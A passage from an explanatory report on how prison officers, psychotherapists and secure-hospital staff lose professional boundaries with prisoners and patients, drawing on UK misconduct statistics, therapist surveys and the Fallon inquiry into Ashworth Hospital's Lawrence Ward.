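| 2020 | 40 | 12 |
| 2021 | 45 | 11 |
| 2022 | 28 | 14 |
| 2023 | 39 | 17 |
| 2024 | 40 | 19 |
| 2025 | 42 | 23 |

The number of investigations hardly changed, apart from a dip in the second year of the pandemic, while penalties almost doubled. Women made up 31 of the 42 officers investigated in the latest year. There were about 22,700 full-time-equivalent officers in these grades in March 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Additional data* (2026), so roughly one in 540 was investigated.

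The Independent's *Surge in prison officers investigated over inappropriate relationships with inmates* reports much more alarming figures, with investigations rising from 51 in 2020 to 144 in 2024. The newspaper got them through a freedom of information request and does not explain what they include.

The ministerial count covers only officers, supervising officers and custodial managers, and only investigations that finished during the financial year. An earlier Ministry of Justice answer about Welsh prisons, based on the same kind of staff records, covered only public-sector prisons and left out criminal investigations by the police. The Independent's count probably includes some of what these figures omit, such as unfinished cases, privately run prisons or staff in other jobs. Junior support grades explain little of the difference, since the total for the year to March 2024 rose only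 from 40 to 49 when the ministry included them in another reply.

The two counts are closer when limited to cases that led to action. Of the 144 officers in The Independent's figure, 30 faced a formal warning or something more serious, compared with 23 penalties in the ministry's latest year. These categories still differ, but most of the gap between the full counts seems to come from different definitions of an investigation. The figure of 144 is therefore a poor starting point for estimating how many officers did something seriously wrong.

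Convictions have risen too. Another Ministry of Justice answer, from 27 March 2026, lists no officers convicted of misconduct in public office over such relationships in 2020, 12 in 2023, six in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Governors blame high turnover, which leaves new recruits with few experienced colleagues to guide them, while the ministry credits better detection. Both could be true. A prosecution can take more than two years, so convictions lag behind the misconduct.

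None of these figures measures how often conditioning happens, because the tables do not separate "inappropriate relationships" that began with a prisoner's scheme from those that began with mutual attraction or an officer's abuse of power.

### Whether the training works

Reviewers regularly recommend more training. Evans and colleagues want staff to learn how small breaches can grow and what warning signs to look for in themselves. But none of the 12 studies in their review tests training by comparing trained staff with similar untrained staff. Most are interviews and surveys about why relationships happen, so the recommendation is based on judgement about what ought to help.

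A good trial would be hard to run. If one officer in 540 comes under investigation each year, a trial would need roughly 25,000 officers in each group to detect whether the course halved that rate within a year. That is more than twice the workforce. A successful course might also increase investigations, because trained officers would report more of what they saw. A smaller study could count how often staff report an approach from a prisoner, but that would only measure whether they speak up, not whether they can resist.

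A recent case shows that trained officers can still become involved with prisoners. On 7 August 2026 a judge in Manchester sentenced Jai Gascoyne and Elle Walton, officers at Buckley Hall prison, for relationships with two prisoners who were brothers. ROCU, the network of regional police units that deal with organised crime, says both women had thorough training in general security, corruption prevention and conditioning. Gascoyne started work in August 2021 and Walton in January 2023.

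The relationships came to light in March 2024, when a drugs dog reacted to Gascoyne as she arrived for work. Officers searched her car and found a card addressed to Dil Nawaz at the prison. They also found a necklace with her initial in his cell, and she was wearing a matching one with a "D". Phone records showed that the two had spent more than 159 hours on calls in under seven weeks. Walton and Nawaz's brother Haq had contacted each other 462 times in about six weeks. Gascoyne received one year and four months in prison and Walton one year and one month. Each brother had a year added to his sentence.

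According to ROCU, Gascoyne and Dil Nawaz discussed marriage in their messages, which included the argument that the prison could do nothing and that she was not bringing in drugs. An officer who has fallen in love may reasonably think that a course on spotting demands for contraband does not apply to her. The two women knew about each other's relationships and referred to themselves as "Mrs N", so each had a colleague to confide in, but one with good reason to keep quiet.

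Two convictions cannot show that the training is useless, because an officer who recognised an approach and reported it would never appear in a police statement. Bronwen Frow-Jones, a researcher at Cardiff University, thinks part of the problem is too little preparation. She told The Independent that recruits with hardly any work experience can go into some of the hardest prisons after eight weeks of training. She favours better training and making it safe for officers to report problems. A longer course may well help, but Gascoyne had more than two years' experience and still did not report herself.

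### Good relations with prisoners and abuse by staff

Training about manipulation can do harm if officers conclude they should keep away from prisoners. Prison researchers use the term *dynamic security* for the safety that comes from respectful relations between staff and prisoners rather than from walls and locks. An officer who talks to prisoners every day may notice that one has stopped eating, or hear that two others are about to fight.

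Evans and colleagues cite research that links good relations between staff and prisoners with less misconduct and better wellbeing among prisoners. This may partly be because it is easier to be friendly on a calm wing. Even so, prisons could hardly manage without good relations. Guards in the 1950s could not run a cell block by force, so modern officers are unlikely to run one by treating everyone in it as a threat.

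Good relations with staff can also serve a manipulator. Frow-Jones says that the prisoners with most influence over drug and phone dealing tend to get on best with staff, so an officer cannot judge a prisoner's intentions by how pleasant he is. The psychologist Hamilton's "boundary seesaw", which Evans and colleagues recommend for training, places good practice between rigid control and excessive care. This helps show officers what to aim for, but it gives no clear point at which kindness has gone too far.

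A more serious objection is that the set-up model reverses the usual balance of power. The 1999 version calls the officer the "victim", although the officer holds the keys and can affect a prisoner's daily life. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Deterring Staff Sexual Abuse of Federal Inmates* (2005) explains that American federal law makes all sexual contact between prison staff and prisoners a crime. It also warns that such abuse can lead staff to smuggle in drugs or weapons. An officer who smuggles in contraband may therefore have started the relationship that led to it.

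Evans and colleagues found several studies in which staff preyed on prisoners. Some staff chose women who had suffered earlier abuse, were addicted to drugs or had mental health problems, much as prisoners in a set-up choose an inexperienced officer. Prisoners gave in because they feared what would happen if they refused or needed protection. In 2021 David Whitfield, a former officer at Low Newton prison in England, was sentenced to six years for demanding sexual favours from 12 vulnerable women. openDemocracy reports that Iain Cocks, an officer at New Hall women's prison, had a relationship with one prisoner and sexually assaulted another.

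An officer who has learned the 14 steps could easily mistake a complaint about a colleague for step 11, spreading rumours. Evans and colleagues review research in which women said that staff ignored or disbelieved their reports and covered up for one another. Nobody has shown that set-up training causes this, and loyalty among officers would explain much of it. But a course that presents prisoners mainly as liars gives staff another excuse to ignore such reports.

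Prisoners do sometimes plan a set-up, as Matt and Sweat did with Mitchell and Gene Palmer, so prisons cannot stop teaching staff about manipulation. But they can choose safeguards that do not depend on guessing who is manipulating whom. Evans and colleagues suggest having an independent team investigate confidential reports from both staff and prisoners, regularly reviewing trusted prisoner jobs, rotating the staff or prisoners involved, and offering employees less contact with prisoners during a personal crisis. They did not test these measures either, but the measures would at least apply in the same way whether the prisoner or the officer acted first.

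## Therapists who lose their professional distance

Psychotherapy requires some emotional involvement. A patient may talk to the same therapist every week for years about things they have told nobody else, and it would be odd if the therapist felt nothing in return. Most therapists manage these feelings well enough, but a few end up paying a patient's rent, confiding in a patient about their own marriage or starting a sexual relationship with a patient.

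Therapists do not oversee patients the way officers oversee prisoners. A therapist's duty is to help the patient, so one who loses her professional distance seldom feels that she has changed sides and is more likely to think she is doing something extra for a person who needs it. She also holds most of the power, and the patient is usually harmed more than she is, unlike in a prison set-up. But therapists have argued for more than a century about how closeness distorts judgement, and they have a routine for catching the problem early.

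### Feelings about patients and the limits of the role

*Countertransference* means the feelings a clinician develops towards a patient, which can distort the clinician's judgement. Gabbard (2005), in *Patient-Therapist Boundary Issues*, describes it as a joint creation in which the patient evokes a reaction and the therapist's own conflicts shape it. For example, a therapist who grew up looking after a depressed mother may find it almost unbearable to end a session while a depressed patient is crying, and may let it run twenty minutes over without asking himself why.

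In 1912 Sigmund Freud urged his colleagues to work like surgeons, who put their feelings aside. Gabbard suspects that this led later analysts to hide feelings about patients that they should have discussed with a supervisor. Freud did not follow his own advice. *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (Gutheil and Gabbard, 1993) reports that he sent patients postcards, lent them books and gave at least one a meal.

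Like Cooke and colleagues in their article on prisons, Gutheil and Gabbard distinguish boundary crossings from boundary violations. They use "crossing" as a neutral term, and a crossing is a violation only if it does harm. They consider it appropriate that one therapist sent flowers to the hospital when a patient gave birth after years of apparent infertility. They consider it exploitation that another had a patient clean his office because she could not pay her bill, and also had her fetch his lunch. Accompanying a patient to a public toilet could be either. Most therapists would have no good reason to do it, but a behaviour therapist might do it to treat a fear of using public toilets.

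A boundary crossing is less likely to do harm if the therapist and patient can talk about it. One analyst agreed to attend a patient's wedding, then decided against it, and later went to the funeral of the patient's first child. They discussed these decisions and agreed that accepting the invitation had been a mistake. The patient felt supported both when the analyst stayed away from the wedding and when the analyst came to the funeral.

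A therapist can violate professional boundaries without sexual contact. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* (2003) opens with a psychiatrist who sold a patient two boats she had never seen and paid her $200 for silver worth $1,600. The patient later declared bankruptcy.

The distinction is harder to apply than these examples suggest. Kroll (2001), in *Boundary Violations*, objects that the distinction depends on the "ultimate effect" of an act, which clinicians judge differently depending on their theory of therapy and how long they wait before judging. A therapist whose grieving patient reaches out for an embrace has to respond before knowing what the effect will be.

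### One therapist's account

Psychotherapy Networker's *The Slippery Slope* (2002) is a first-person account by a social worker writing as Susan Rowan. In the summer of 1993 she began marital therapy at a psychiatric hospital with a patient she calls Cara, who had suffered severe abuse as a child and had repeatedly tried to kill herself. Rowan's own ten-year relationship had recently ended, she was drinking alone at night, and she depended on her work for emotional support.

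She began by extending her meetings with Cara and taking long walks with her in the hospital grounds. She felt protective, and doubted that the other staff could stop Cara from harming herself.

Cara's discharge should have ended the contact, but a week later Cara rang about a personal problem and Rowan took the call. Rowan gave Cara her pager number, and within a couple of months they were talking almost daily. Rowan told herself they were becoming friends. When Cara had no money for food, Rowan rang social services and told herself she was only acting as Cara's advocate. Later she found Cara badly injured from cutting herself, called an ambulance and stayed behind to clean up the blood so that Cara's young twins wouldn't see it.

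Next Rowan bought groceries, then paid the rent and the household bills. An older sister had once paid for Rowan's education, and Rowan told herself she was helping Cara in the same way, just until Cara could manage alone. They exchanged letters about their most intimate thoughts, played tennis and took an art class together. Eventually, after drinking heavily, Rowan told Cara she thought she was falling in love with her, and they had several sexual encounters.

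By then Rowan could no longer justify her behaviour to herself. She knew that a therapist must not sleep with a client, even a former one, and she felt disgusted with herself. The two agreed to stop having sex, but Rowan kept giving Cara money, about $40,000 in all. When Rowan cut off contact, Cara reported her, and Rowan admitted what she had done. She lost her job, went bankrupt and could not practise for two years. Cara continued to cut herself and had less confidence that therapy could help her.

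Nearly everything Rowan told herself was about Cara's welfare, and some of it was true, since the twins were better off not seeing the blood. A reminder to put the client first would not have stopped her, because she thought she was already doing that. Her account is one-sided, however, and Cara might tell the story differently. Rowan also wrote it after years of therapy and ethics instruction, which may have encouraged her to see a neater progression than there was.

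### How many therapists admit sexual contact

According to Courtois's *Revisiting the Topic of Sexual Boundary Violations by Psychotherapists*, the early estimates of how many therapists have sex with patients came from anonymous surveys of therapists. *Sexual Intimacy in Psychology Training* (Pope, Levenson and Schover, 1979) and *Psychiatrist-Patient Sexual Contact* (Gartrell and colleagues, 1986) reported fairly high figures. *Dual Relationships Between Therapist and Client* (Borys and Pope, 1989) and *National Survey of Social Workers' Sexual Attraction to Their Clients* (Bernsen and colleagues, 1994) reported lower ones.

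| American survey | Sent to | Response rate | Men admitting contact | Women admitting contact |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pope and colleagues, 1979 | 1,000 psychologists | 48% | 12% | 3% |
| Gartrell and colleagues, 1986 | 5,574 psychiatrists | 26% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Borys and Pope, 1989 | 4,800 psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers | about half | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Bernsen and colleagues, 1994 | 1,000 social workers | 45% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

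The figures were lower after the 1970s, though they did not fall steadily. Therapists may have behaved better once patients began to sue and licensing boards took complaints more seriously. They may also have become less willing to admit, even anonymously, to something that could end a career. The surveys covered different professions and not always the same conduct, so they do not show how much of the fall was real.

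A later review, *A Cautionary Tale About Boundary Violations in Psychodynamic Psychotherapy and Psychoanalysis*, gives a range of 0.9% to 12% and a median of about 6%, with men involved roughly three times as often as women. The work it cites for these figures dates from 1977 to 1999, so 6% is an estimate for an earlier generation of therapists.

The estimate is uncertain even for psychiatrists. About 6% of those who answered Gartrell and colleagues' questionnaire admitted sexual contact with a patient, but nearly three-quarters of those who received it did not answer. The true rate would be below 2% if none of the nonrespondents had had such contact, and over 10% if they had done so twice as often as the respondents. Both calculations assume that everyone who replied told the truth.

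Researchers can also survey patients, which avoids relying on therapists to report themselves, although patients may keep quiet too. *#patientstoo*, a representative survey of the German public, found that sexual contact with psychotherapists was conspicuously frequent, given that only 7–10% of Germans have ever had psychotherapy. Such surveys count patients rather than therapists, and one therapist can harm many patients.

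### Experienced therapists who think their case is special

Only a minority of therapists who sleep with a patient are predators who will do it again, according to *Analysts Who Commit Sexual Boundary Violations* (Celenza and Gabbard, 2003), which draws on more than 200 cases that Celenza and Gabbard had assessed or treated. Of the 48 therapists Celenza saw, 36 had been involved with only one patient. Gabbard saw more than 150 and classed fewer than a quarter as psychopathic or severely narcissistic predators. The true share of predators is probably higher, because predators often deny everything and refuse assessment, as Celenza and Gabbard acknowledge.

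The therapists involved with a single patient were typically going through a crisis such as a divorce, a bereavement or a lawsuit. Some believed they had found true love. Others gave in step by step to a demanding and often suicidal patient, first waiving the fee, then taking calls at night, then holding the patient during sessions. Many did acceptable work with their other patients throughout, so a colleague reviewing one of those cases would have found nothing wrong.

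Experience does not seem to offer much protection. Elite Learning's *California Psychology 27-Hour Ebook Continuing Education* describes a study by Irons and Schneider of 137 professionals who had offended. They classed only 8% as naive newcomers, while 24% were in mid- or late career and had become isolated and resentful. This shows that offending is not mainly a beginner's mistake, though it does not prove that older therapists are riskier, since newcomers may be a small part of the profession.

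Gabbard considers isolated practice one of the greatest risk factors. This is plausible because a therapist who works alone has no colleague to question why one patient's appointments keep moving to the evening. But many therapists work alone without harming patients, and the published case series do not compare offenders with them.

Therapists who get into trouble also tend to think that the usual rules do not fit a particular patient. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* notes that requests for advice often begin, "I don't usually do this with my patients, but in this case". Senior therapists may think they have good enough control to take such risks. One of them refused a consultation because he knew the consultant would tell him to end the relationship. He evidently understood the rule, so another ethics course would have taught him little. Gabbard had once hoped that teaching clinicians about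 early lapses would help prevent serious ones, but by 2016 he thought this had been naive, according to *Clinicians Need to Be Sensitive to Patient-Doctor Boundaries, Says Gabbard* (Psychiatric News, 2016).

### The slippery slope and the base-rate objection

Gutheil and Gabbard think sexual misconduct usually begins with something minor. A sudden move from talking to sex is rare. In a common sequence, the therapist and patient start using first names, then chat about personal matters, then touch, perhaps with a pat on the shoulder and later a hug. They then meet outside the office for lunch, later for dinner and films, and finally have sex. This "slippery slope" argument implies that therapists and their colleagues should take the early steps seriously.

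According to an article in Psychiatric Times, the idea came from clinicians who had assessed, treated or testified for exploited patients and looked back at what had happened before the sex. Kroll accepts that a gradual loss of boundaries comes before most sexual relationships with patients, but he objects that one cannot reason backwards from this. To know whether using first names is a warning sign, one would also need to know how many therapists use them and never exploit anyone.

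Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 therapists will at some point have sex with a patient, and that 19 of those 20 (95%) regularly let sessions run over beforehand. Suppose also that 294 of the other 980 therapists (30%) regularly let sessions run over. Of the 313 therapists who show this warning sign, only 19, or about 6%, go on to have sex with a patient, so an employer who accused all 313 would be wrong about 294 of them.

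The sign is still somewhat informative, because the risk among these therapists is three times the 2% in the whole group. A sign that is rare among harmless therapists would be much more useful. Suppose 12 of the 20 offenders hide their contact with the patient from their supervisor, and only 20 of the other 980 therapists do. Then 12 of the 32 who hide it, or about 38%, go on to have sex with the patient. Looking for secrecy would miss eight offenders, and a supervisor would struggle to spot it. Still, the example suggests that secrecy deserves more attention than long sessions do.

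Gutheil and Gabbard had warned about this kind of error. In a Massachusetts case, the licensing board held that the "undisputed level of intimacy" between a doctor and a patient supported the inference that they had had sex. The doctor was eventually exonerated. Some lawyers even treated it as suspicious for a patient to have the last appointment of the day, although one patient always has to.

The slippery slope is therefore a reasonable basis for asking a colleague about a patient, since a mistaken question does little harm, but a poor one for deciding that the colleague has done something wrong.

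### The Exploitation Index

In 1990 the psychiatrists Epstein and Simon published the Exploitation Index, a questionnaire that therapists can use to check their own behaviour for early warning signs. Therapists report how often they do things such as enjoy romantic daydreams about a patient, compare a patient favourably with their own partner, seek social contact outside appointments, or make exceptions for a patient they find attractive or impressive.

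*Assessing Boundary Violations in Psychotherapy* (Epstein, Simon and Kay, 1992) reported the answers of 532 psychiatrists. At least one question had alerted 43% of them to behaviour they thought could undermine treatment, and 29% felt prompted to change something. The index does seem to make people think, but the survey did not test whether high scorers are more likely to harm a patient, which would require following the psychiatrists for years.

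The base-rate problem applies here too. *Confronting Risky Temptations in Professional Practice*, whose list of red flags draws partly on Epstein and Simon's work, points out that many of these flags are normal human reactions. A therapist can also answer every question on the index honestly and then decide that the result does not apply to her because she believes this patient is different. The index is probably most useful to therapists who are already somewhat worried.

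### Warmth as part of treatment

A therapist who worries too much about boundaries may become cold, which can also harm patients. Kroll argues that sympathetic attention and hope contribute more to successful therapy than particular techniques do, so telling therapists to be neutral makes little sense. He retells the story of a patient who was distressed about her seriously ill baby and whose analyst, a trainee, responded impersonally. She quit after the next session because the analyst still had not asked how the baby was.

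Kroll also cites a study of trauma patients by Dalenberg. Patients who asked for personal information or non-sexual touch were much more distressed when the therapist refused without explanation than when the therapist agreed within limits or explained the decision. The study relied on patients' own reports, and a patient may welcome something that later harms them, as when Cara thanked Rowan effusively for the groceries.

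Gabbard partly agrees with this. He thinks beginners who become rigid and remote have misunderstood boundaries, which exist so that a therapist can safely be warm and spontaneous. Refusing to return a bereaved patient's embrace may do more harm than returning it. In *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, Gutheil and Gabbard (1998) likewise complained that some clinicians had become too rigid and defensive. They and Kroll disagree about which everyday acts count as crossings, but neither side recommends coldness as a safeguard.

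### Clinical supervision

The profession's main safeguard is *clinical supervision*, in which therapists regularly discuss their cases, and their own reactions to them, with a colleague who does not treat the patient. Trainees often have it every week, while experienced therapists may pay a consultant or meet with a group of peers. In a typical session, the therapist describes a patient from notes or plays a recording. The supervisor asks what happened, what the therapist felt and why they responded as they did, and the two plan the next appointment.

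Gutheil and Gabbard describe a therapist who offered a crying client a tissue from a hand-tooled leather case and impulsively told her to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist came to see the gift as an attempt to head off the client's anger, which the therapist had sensed beneath her sadness. A supervisor may also notice that one patient has stopped paying or has appointments at odd hours. Gabbard recommends weekly peer groups because their members get to know each other's usual practice well enough to spot a change.

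Some evidence suggests that supervision improves treatment. Bambling and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical Supervision*, assigned 127 people with depression to supervised or unsupervised therapists, and those with supervised therapists improved more. But the trial did not measure boundary violations. *A Cautionary Tale* calls supervisors' record of preventing these violations "modest at best" and cites no controlled study of whether supervision prevents them. Such a study would need a very large number of therapists, for the same reason that a trial of prison training would need a very large number of officers.

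A supervisor usually hears only what the therapist chooses to mention. *Nature, Extent, and Importance of What Psychotherapy Trainees Do Not Disclose to Their Supervisors* (Ladany et al., 1996) surveyed 108 trainees and found that almost all had withheld something, including clinical mistakes in 44% of cases. Colleagues can discourage honesty without meaning to. In PESI's *It's Just a Little Crush*, a therapist recalls that her consultation group fell uncomfortably silent when somebody brought up falling in love with a client. Gabbard sensibly advises therapists to tell a consultant whatever they feel unable to say, but only the therapist can apply this rule.

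Supervisors can also make matters worse. Rowan left her family therapy supervisor to work under a charismatic psychiatrist, who told her over dinner that he was having an affair with a client and listed famous analysts who had done the same. *This Couldn't Happen to Me* describes a therapist who did not know how to handle a patient's erotic feelings for her. Two levels of senior supervisors could not help, and she ended the therapy on their recommendation. The patient hung around the clinic hoping for an explanation, and staff thought he might be a stalker.

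A British disciplinary case, HCPTS's *Dr Elinor Harper* (2021), shows that even regular supervision may reveal little. The tribunal found that Harper, a psychologist, began a personal or sexual relationship with a patient in about September 2018 and continued to treat him. It struck her off the register. Harper did not attend the hearing and said that some of the allegations amounted to libel. Her manager, who also supervised her, testified that they had regular, friendly meetings in which either could raise concerns. Harper may have found it harder to confide in a supervisor who was also her manager, and long periods of sick leave in early 2019 would have left fewer chances to do so. The manager asked her about the relationship in October 2019 only because the patient's former wife had complained, and Harper denied it.

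## How staff lost control of a ward at Ashworth Hospital

Ashworth Hospital, near Liverpool, is one of England's three high-security psychiatric hospitals. In the mid-1990s, a team of doctors, nurses, psychologists and social workers there let patients on one ward run businesses, hold cash cards and receive regular visits from a child. Much of what went wrong on the ward happened in front of several colleagues at once, whereas a therapist can hide a relationship with a patient from a clinical supervisor.

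The main account is the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into the Personality Disorder Unit* (Fallon, Bluglass and colleagues, 1999), from a public inquiry led by Peter Fallon, a retired judge. It draws on hearings with staff and patients, police statements and the hospital's own investigations. Many of the witnesses had careers to defend, but the hospital's documents support much of the report.

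### The 1992 inquiry and its reforms

Seven years earlier, another inquiry had condemned Ashworth for nearly the opposite fault, harsh treatment of patients. After a television documentary alleged that staff ill-treated patients, the government asked the barrister Sir Louis Blom-Cooper to investigate. Statewatch's *UK* (1992) quotes his conclusion that the regime was "brutalising, stagnant and oppressive". Patients and relatives had complained of bullying by "mini-Hitlers", and some alleged that staff singled out black patients for victimisation.

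Blom-Cooper made 90 recommendations, including easier visits, better access to telephones and a stronger complaints system. Ministers wanted quick results, and one manager recalled having six weeks to respond. A task force then moved most decisions about patients to a "patient care team" on each ward. Wards stopped locking patients in their rooms at night, and patients normally received their post unopened.

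Fallon and colleagues accepted a kinder regime for many mentally ill patients, but objected that the hospital relaxed its rules in the same way for men with severe personality disorders, whom Blom-Cooper had barely mentioned. These men had lasting patterns of behaviour that made them dangerous to others, and many had committed violent or sexual crimes. In April 1994 the hospital formally opened a unit of six wards for more than a hundred of them.

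The reforms also turned privileges into rights. Nurses had once let trustworthy patients use the telephone, but now they had to justify refusing it to untrustworthy ones. Nurses feared complaints, and a union official said that staff who voiced concerns risked being called dinosaurs. One patient told a manager that for men like him the reforms were like giving children the keys to a sweet shop.

But the problem predated the reforms. Joy Kinsley, a former prison governor, audited the hospital's security shortly before Blom-Cooper's report came out. Staff on Lawrence Ward, later the centre of the scandal, told her that searching mattered less with their type of patient. On another ward, where one patient had killed another in 1990, investigators found that staff ignored sexual activity and had no rules about it. So the hospital had harsh and lax wards at the same time. The reforms spread the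 laxity and made it harder to challenge.

### What patients obtained on Lawrence Ward

Lawrence Ward held about 25 men and had the best reputation in the unit. Patients hoped to earn a place there, and the hospital showed it to official visitors. The ward's mission statement described a "democratic community", and staff did not routinely search rooms.

The ward shop began when patients complained about prices in the main hospital shop. Mr Moran, who became ward manager in October 1993, let them sell chocolate and lemonade to raise money for the ward. Turnover grew from about £50 a month to an average of about £1,400 a month in the first ten months of 1996. A patient kept the accounts on his own computer, and staff generally could not get into the shop. Another patient ran a second shop from his bedroom, which held so much stock that he had no room to lie on his bed and nobody could have searched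 the room properly.

Patients paid each other with transfer forms that staff had to sign. The finance department added an ink stamp as extra protection against forgery, but its busy clerks came to rely on the stamp and stopped checking every signature. Patients told investigators that they kept stacks of the forms to record sales of goods that did not exist. The forms recorded several transfers of one printer that probably never existed.

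In September 1996 staff found hard-core videos in the room that had housed the ward shop. Six contained child pornography, bestiality or both. Patients could also get illegal drugs, though apparently no more easily than elsewhere in the hospital.

The most serious failure involved the eight-year-old daughter of a former patient. Over several years she came to the ward hundreds of times and spent time, often unsupervised, with two men who had long records of sexual crimes against children. One of them visited her at home while on escorted leave. Fallon and colleagues concluded that the contact was grooming for sexual abuse. Clinical staff did nothing to stop it, and some thought it was good for the patient.

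### How the team came to allow it

No one on the staff decided to give patients all of this. Moran said that searches had gradually stopped because each one needed two people, and often only two were on duty. Nobody had told him that the lack of searches was causing trouble, so he did not raise it with the care team. Each of the managers who followed him inherited a slightly looser ward. The unit's first security liaison officer blamed conditioning, which British prisons warn their officers about. An inquiry had recently described it at Whitemoor prison, where six men escaped from a special unit in 1994.

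The team's defence of cash cards shows how far it had adopted the patients' point of view. In September 1993 it let three patients manage their own money and use cash cards. The security department banned the cards in March 1995, and senior managers confirmed the ban in July. The ward manager then drafted a policy to bring them back, arguing that 18 months of use had produced no evidence of abuse, but nobody had looked for any. In October the ward's consultant psychiatrist, Ian Strickland, wrote that the cards posed no security risk. The argument went on until May 1996, when James Murphy, the unit's new clinical director, asked the team which part of "no" they did not understand. Four months later a patient called Steven Daggett ran away during a trip to Liverpool and paid his expenses with cash cards.

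The team told patients not to use the cards while the argument continued, but it made the mistake of vouching for the patients without checking on them. The girl's visits show more clearly that staff had been won over, because some of them put what they took to be a patient's interests ahead of a child's safety.

Some staff were worn out or afraid of complaints, so attachment does not explain everything. Daggett suspected that an influential patient had some hold over the doctors, but Fallon and colleagues found no evidence of this. The hospital dismissed Daggett's escort nurse for gross misconduct. Other patients had often asked for that nurse because he was lax.

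The ward's calm also protected it from scrutiny. Between July 1994 and August 1997, Lawrence Ward had only 1.6% of the unit's serious incidents, while an equal share among the six wards would have been about 17%. The security liaison officer often missed Lawrence's meetings because they clashed with those of a more troubled ward. Managers sent staff there to ease them back into work after long sick leave. But patients who are getting what they want have little reason to fight, and the team moved patients who caused trouble to other wards, which also kept the incident figure low.

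In *Against the Odds*, Willmott (2001) studied the unit after the scandal broke and argued that its ward staff focused mainly on keeping order. They did this by knowing the patients and negotiating good relationships with them. This takes skill and can prevent violence, but a team can keep a ward quiet this way and still miss what the patients are doing.

### Relational security and the boundary seesaw

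Secure hospitals use the term *relational security* for the safety that comes from knowing patients well while keeping the professional role. It is similar to dynamic security in prisons. Fallon and colleagues considered this knowledge central to good security, but only within clear rules. Some rules should bind everyone, while staff can adapt others to the patient. Lawrence Ward's team decided that it knew its patients well enough not to search them routinely. This reasoning is circular, because a search is one of the few ways to check whether staff know a patient as well as they think.

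In August 1996, a patient at Broadmoor, another high-security hospital, attacked a visiting priest with a mug and could have killed him. Staff had not thought this patient especially likely to be violent. Broadmoor later introduced random searches for everyone, and five patients challenged the policy in court. Chandra Ghosh, a psychiatrist there, gave evidence that searching patients without consent would damage their trust in staff and could distress those who had suffered abuse. The Court of Appeal upheld the policy in February 1998. By then the hospital had agreed that its medical director would decide whenever a patient's own doctor objected to a search. Random searches also spare nurses from having to single out a patient they like.

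The *boundary seesaw*, a model by the psychologist Laura Hamilton, places staff between two extremes. The controller relies on rules and punishment and keeps patients at a distance, while the pacifier tries to rescue patients or keep them happy. The negotiator, in the middle, explains the limits, listens to objections and applies the limits consistently. Warning signs of too much control include refusing requests without giving a reason and treating every conversation as a risk. Warning signs of over-involvement include doing special favours, talking about one's own problems, avoiding confrontation and feeling that no one else understands a patient.

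English training material on relational security lists four things for staff to watch: the team itself, the mix of patients, life on the ward and contact with the outside world. Lawrence Ward had warning signs in all four. The team let two favoured patients have extra video recorders, one of them supposedly for copying gardening programmes. Patients described an inner circle that intimidated the others. Some rooms were too full to search, and the girl's father regularly delivered goods to the ward by car.

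These signs help a nurse who has drifted away from her colleagues, because she can compare her behaviour with theirs. They help less when the whole team drifts together, because everyone's idea of the middle moves too. The prison studies that Evans and colleagues reviewed do not show whether training in the seesaw changes behaviour. Lack of knowledge was also not the main problem on Lawrence Ward, since consultant psychiatrists led the team and knew more than most people about manipulation by patients with personality disorders.

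Moran's career suggests that the setting mattered more. On Lawrence Ward he went along with the lack of searches and approved the shop. In June 1994 he moved to Owen Ward, in the same unit, just after a patient there had taken two people hostage. He said he could start from scratch and run the ward as he saw fit, and that he ignored its care team. Owen Ward gained a good reputation. Moran was the same man with similar patients on both wards, though the crisis had given him unusual authority on Owen Ward and this is partly his own account.

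### Who raised the alarm

In April 1994 Zona Crispin, a psychiatrist on Owen Ward, warned in writing that patients there were drinking and taking drugs, and that staff might be supplying them. On 1 June the ward manager asked to move both patients and staff elsewhere. Neither got an effective response. A week after the manager's request, the patient took a psychologist and the man she was seeing hostage at knifepoint.

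Crispin was later one of two consultants on Lawrence Ward. She pressed for random drug tests, but said she had no evidence of a significant drug problem there. Strickland, the other consultant, had also worked on Owen Ward. Someone who recognises one team's failings can evidently miss similar failings in another team she belongs to.

Nurses on Lawrence Ward kept a book of concerns for staff meetings. In July 1996 they wrote that the girl's visits needed urgent attention and that the garden was hard to observe. In October they asked why nobody had dealt with these points properly. Their notes went to the ward manager, who belonged to the team that was allowing the visits. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into the Personality Disorder Unit*, a response to the inquiry, deplores the failure of the unit's staff "even to realise what was going on", which is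 unfair to these nurses, who did realise.

A second person who has to report to the same team is therefore a weak check. Even separate departments can fail if each relies on the other. Gate officers gave cars a quick look because they thought ward staff would search them thoroughly, while ward staff thought the gate officers had already done so.

Outsiders also missed a lot. Official reviewers who visited Lawrence Ward in February 1996 noted that patients controlled the locks on their own rooms, but recorded no safety concerns. Outsiders can also do little without access to records or the power to insist on an answer. The Health Advisory Service, a national body that reviewed hospitals, praised many of Ashworth's changes after a visit in 1994, but the hospital's governing authority had not shown it a damning review of the women's wards. In 1992, Bradford's social services department had asked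 the hospital for information about the girl's father, and nobody replied.

Daggett, the patient who ran away, made the matter public. He telephoned his allegations from a bar in Amsterdam, according to Laurance (1999), in *Fallon inquiry*. Daggett was a convicted sex offender who wanted a transfer to a less secure hospital, so managers had reason to doubt him. But after his return he set out his claims in a 24-page document, and Fallon and colleagues found his description of the ward largely accurate, though they thought he had probably exaggerated the drug dealing and the amount of cash in circulation.

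Daggett described his concerns to Murphy and another manager on 29 October 1996. Janice Miles, the chief executive, received the document on 25 November, and Murphy stopped young children's visits to the unit four days later. But the hospital did not search the whole ward until 17 January 1997. Miles said she wanted to act calmly and avoid the tension of Christmas. Patients expected a search, and one later said he had wiped around fifty videotapes. The hospital did not tell the police about possible child abuse until 28 January.

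Miles treated the document as a patient's complaint and did not send it to the officials who commissioned the hospital's services. In early February Murphy bypassed her and briefed the officials' director at a private dinner. The MP Alice Mahon also took the allegations to the government, and she later received threatening phone calls, as Hansard (1999) records. The health secretary announced the public inquiry on 7 February.

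Fallon and colleagues found that four critical internal reports had never reached the people who needed them. One was the report of the investigation into the hostage-taking on Owen Ward. It had 59 pages and another 385 pages of appendices, but staff received a nine-page version. Fallon and colleagues suggested that somebody would have examined the unit years earlier if the hospital had published the full report in 1994.

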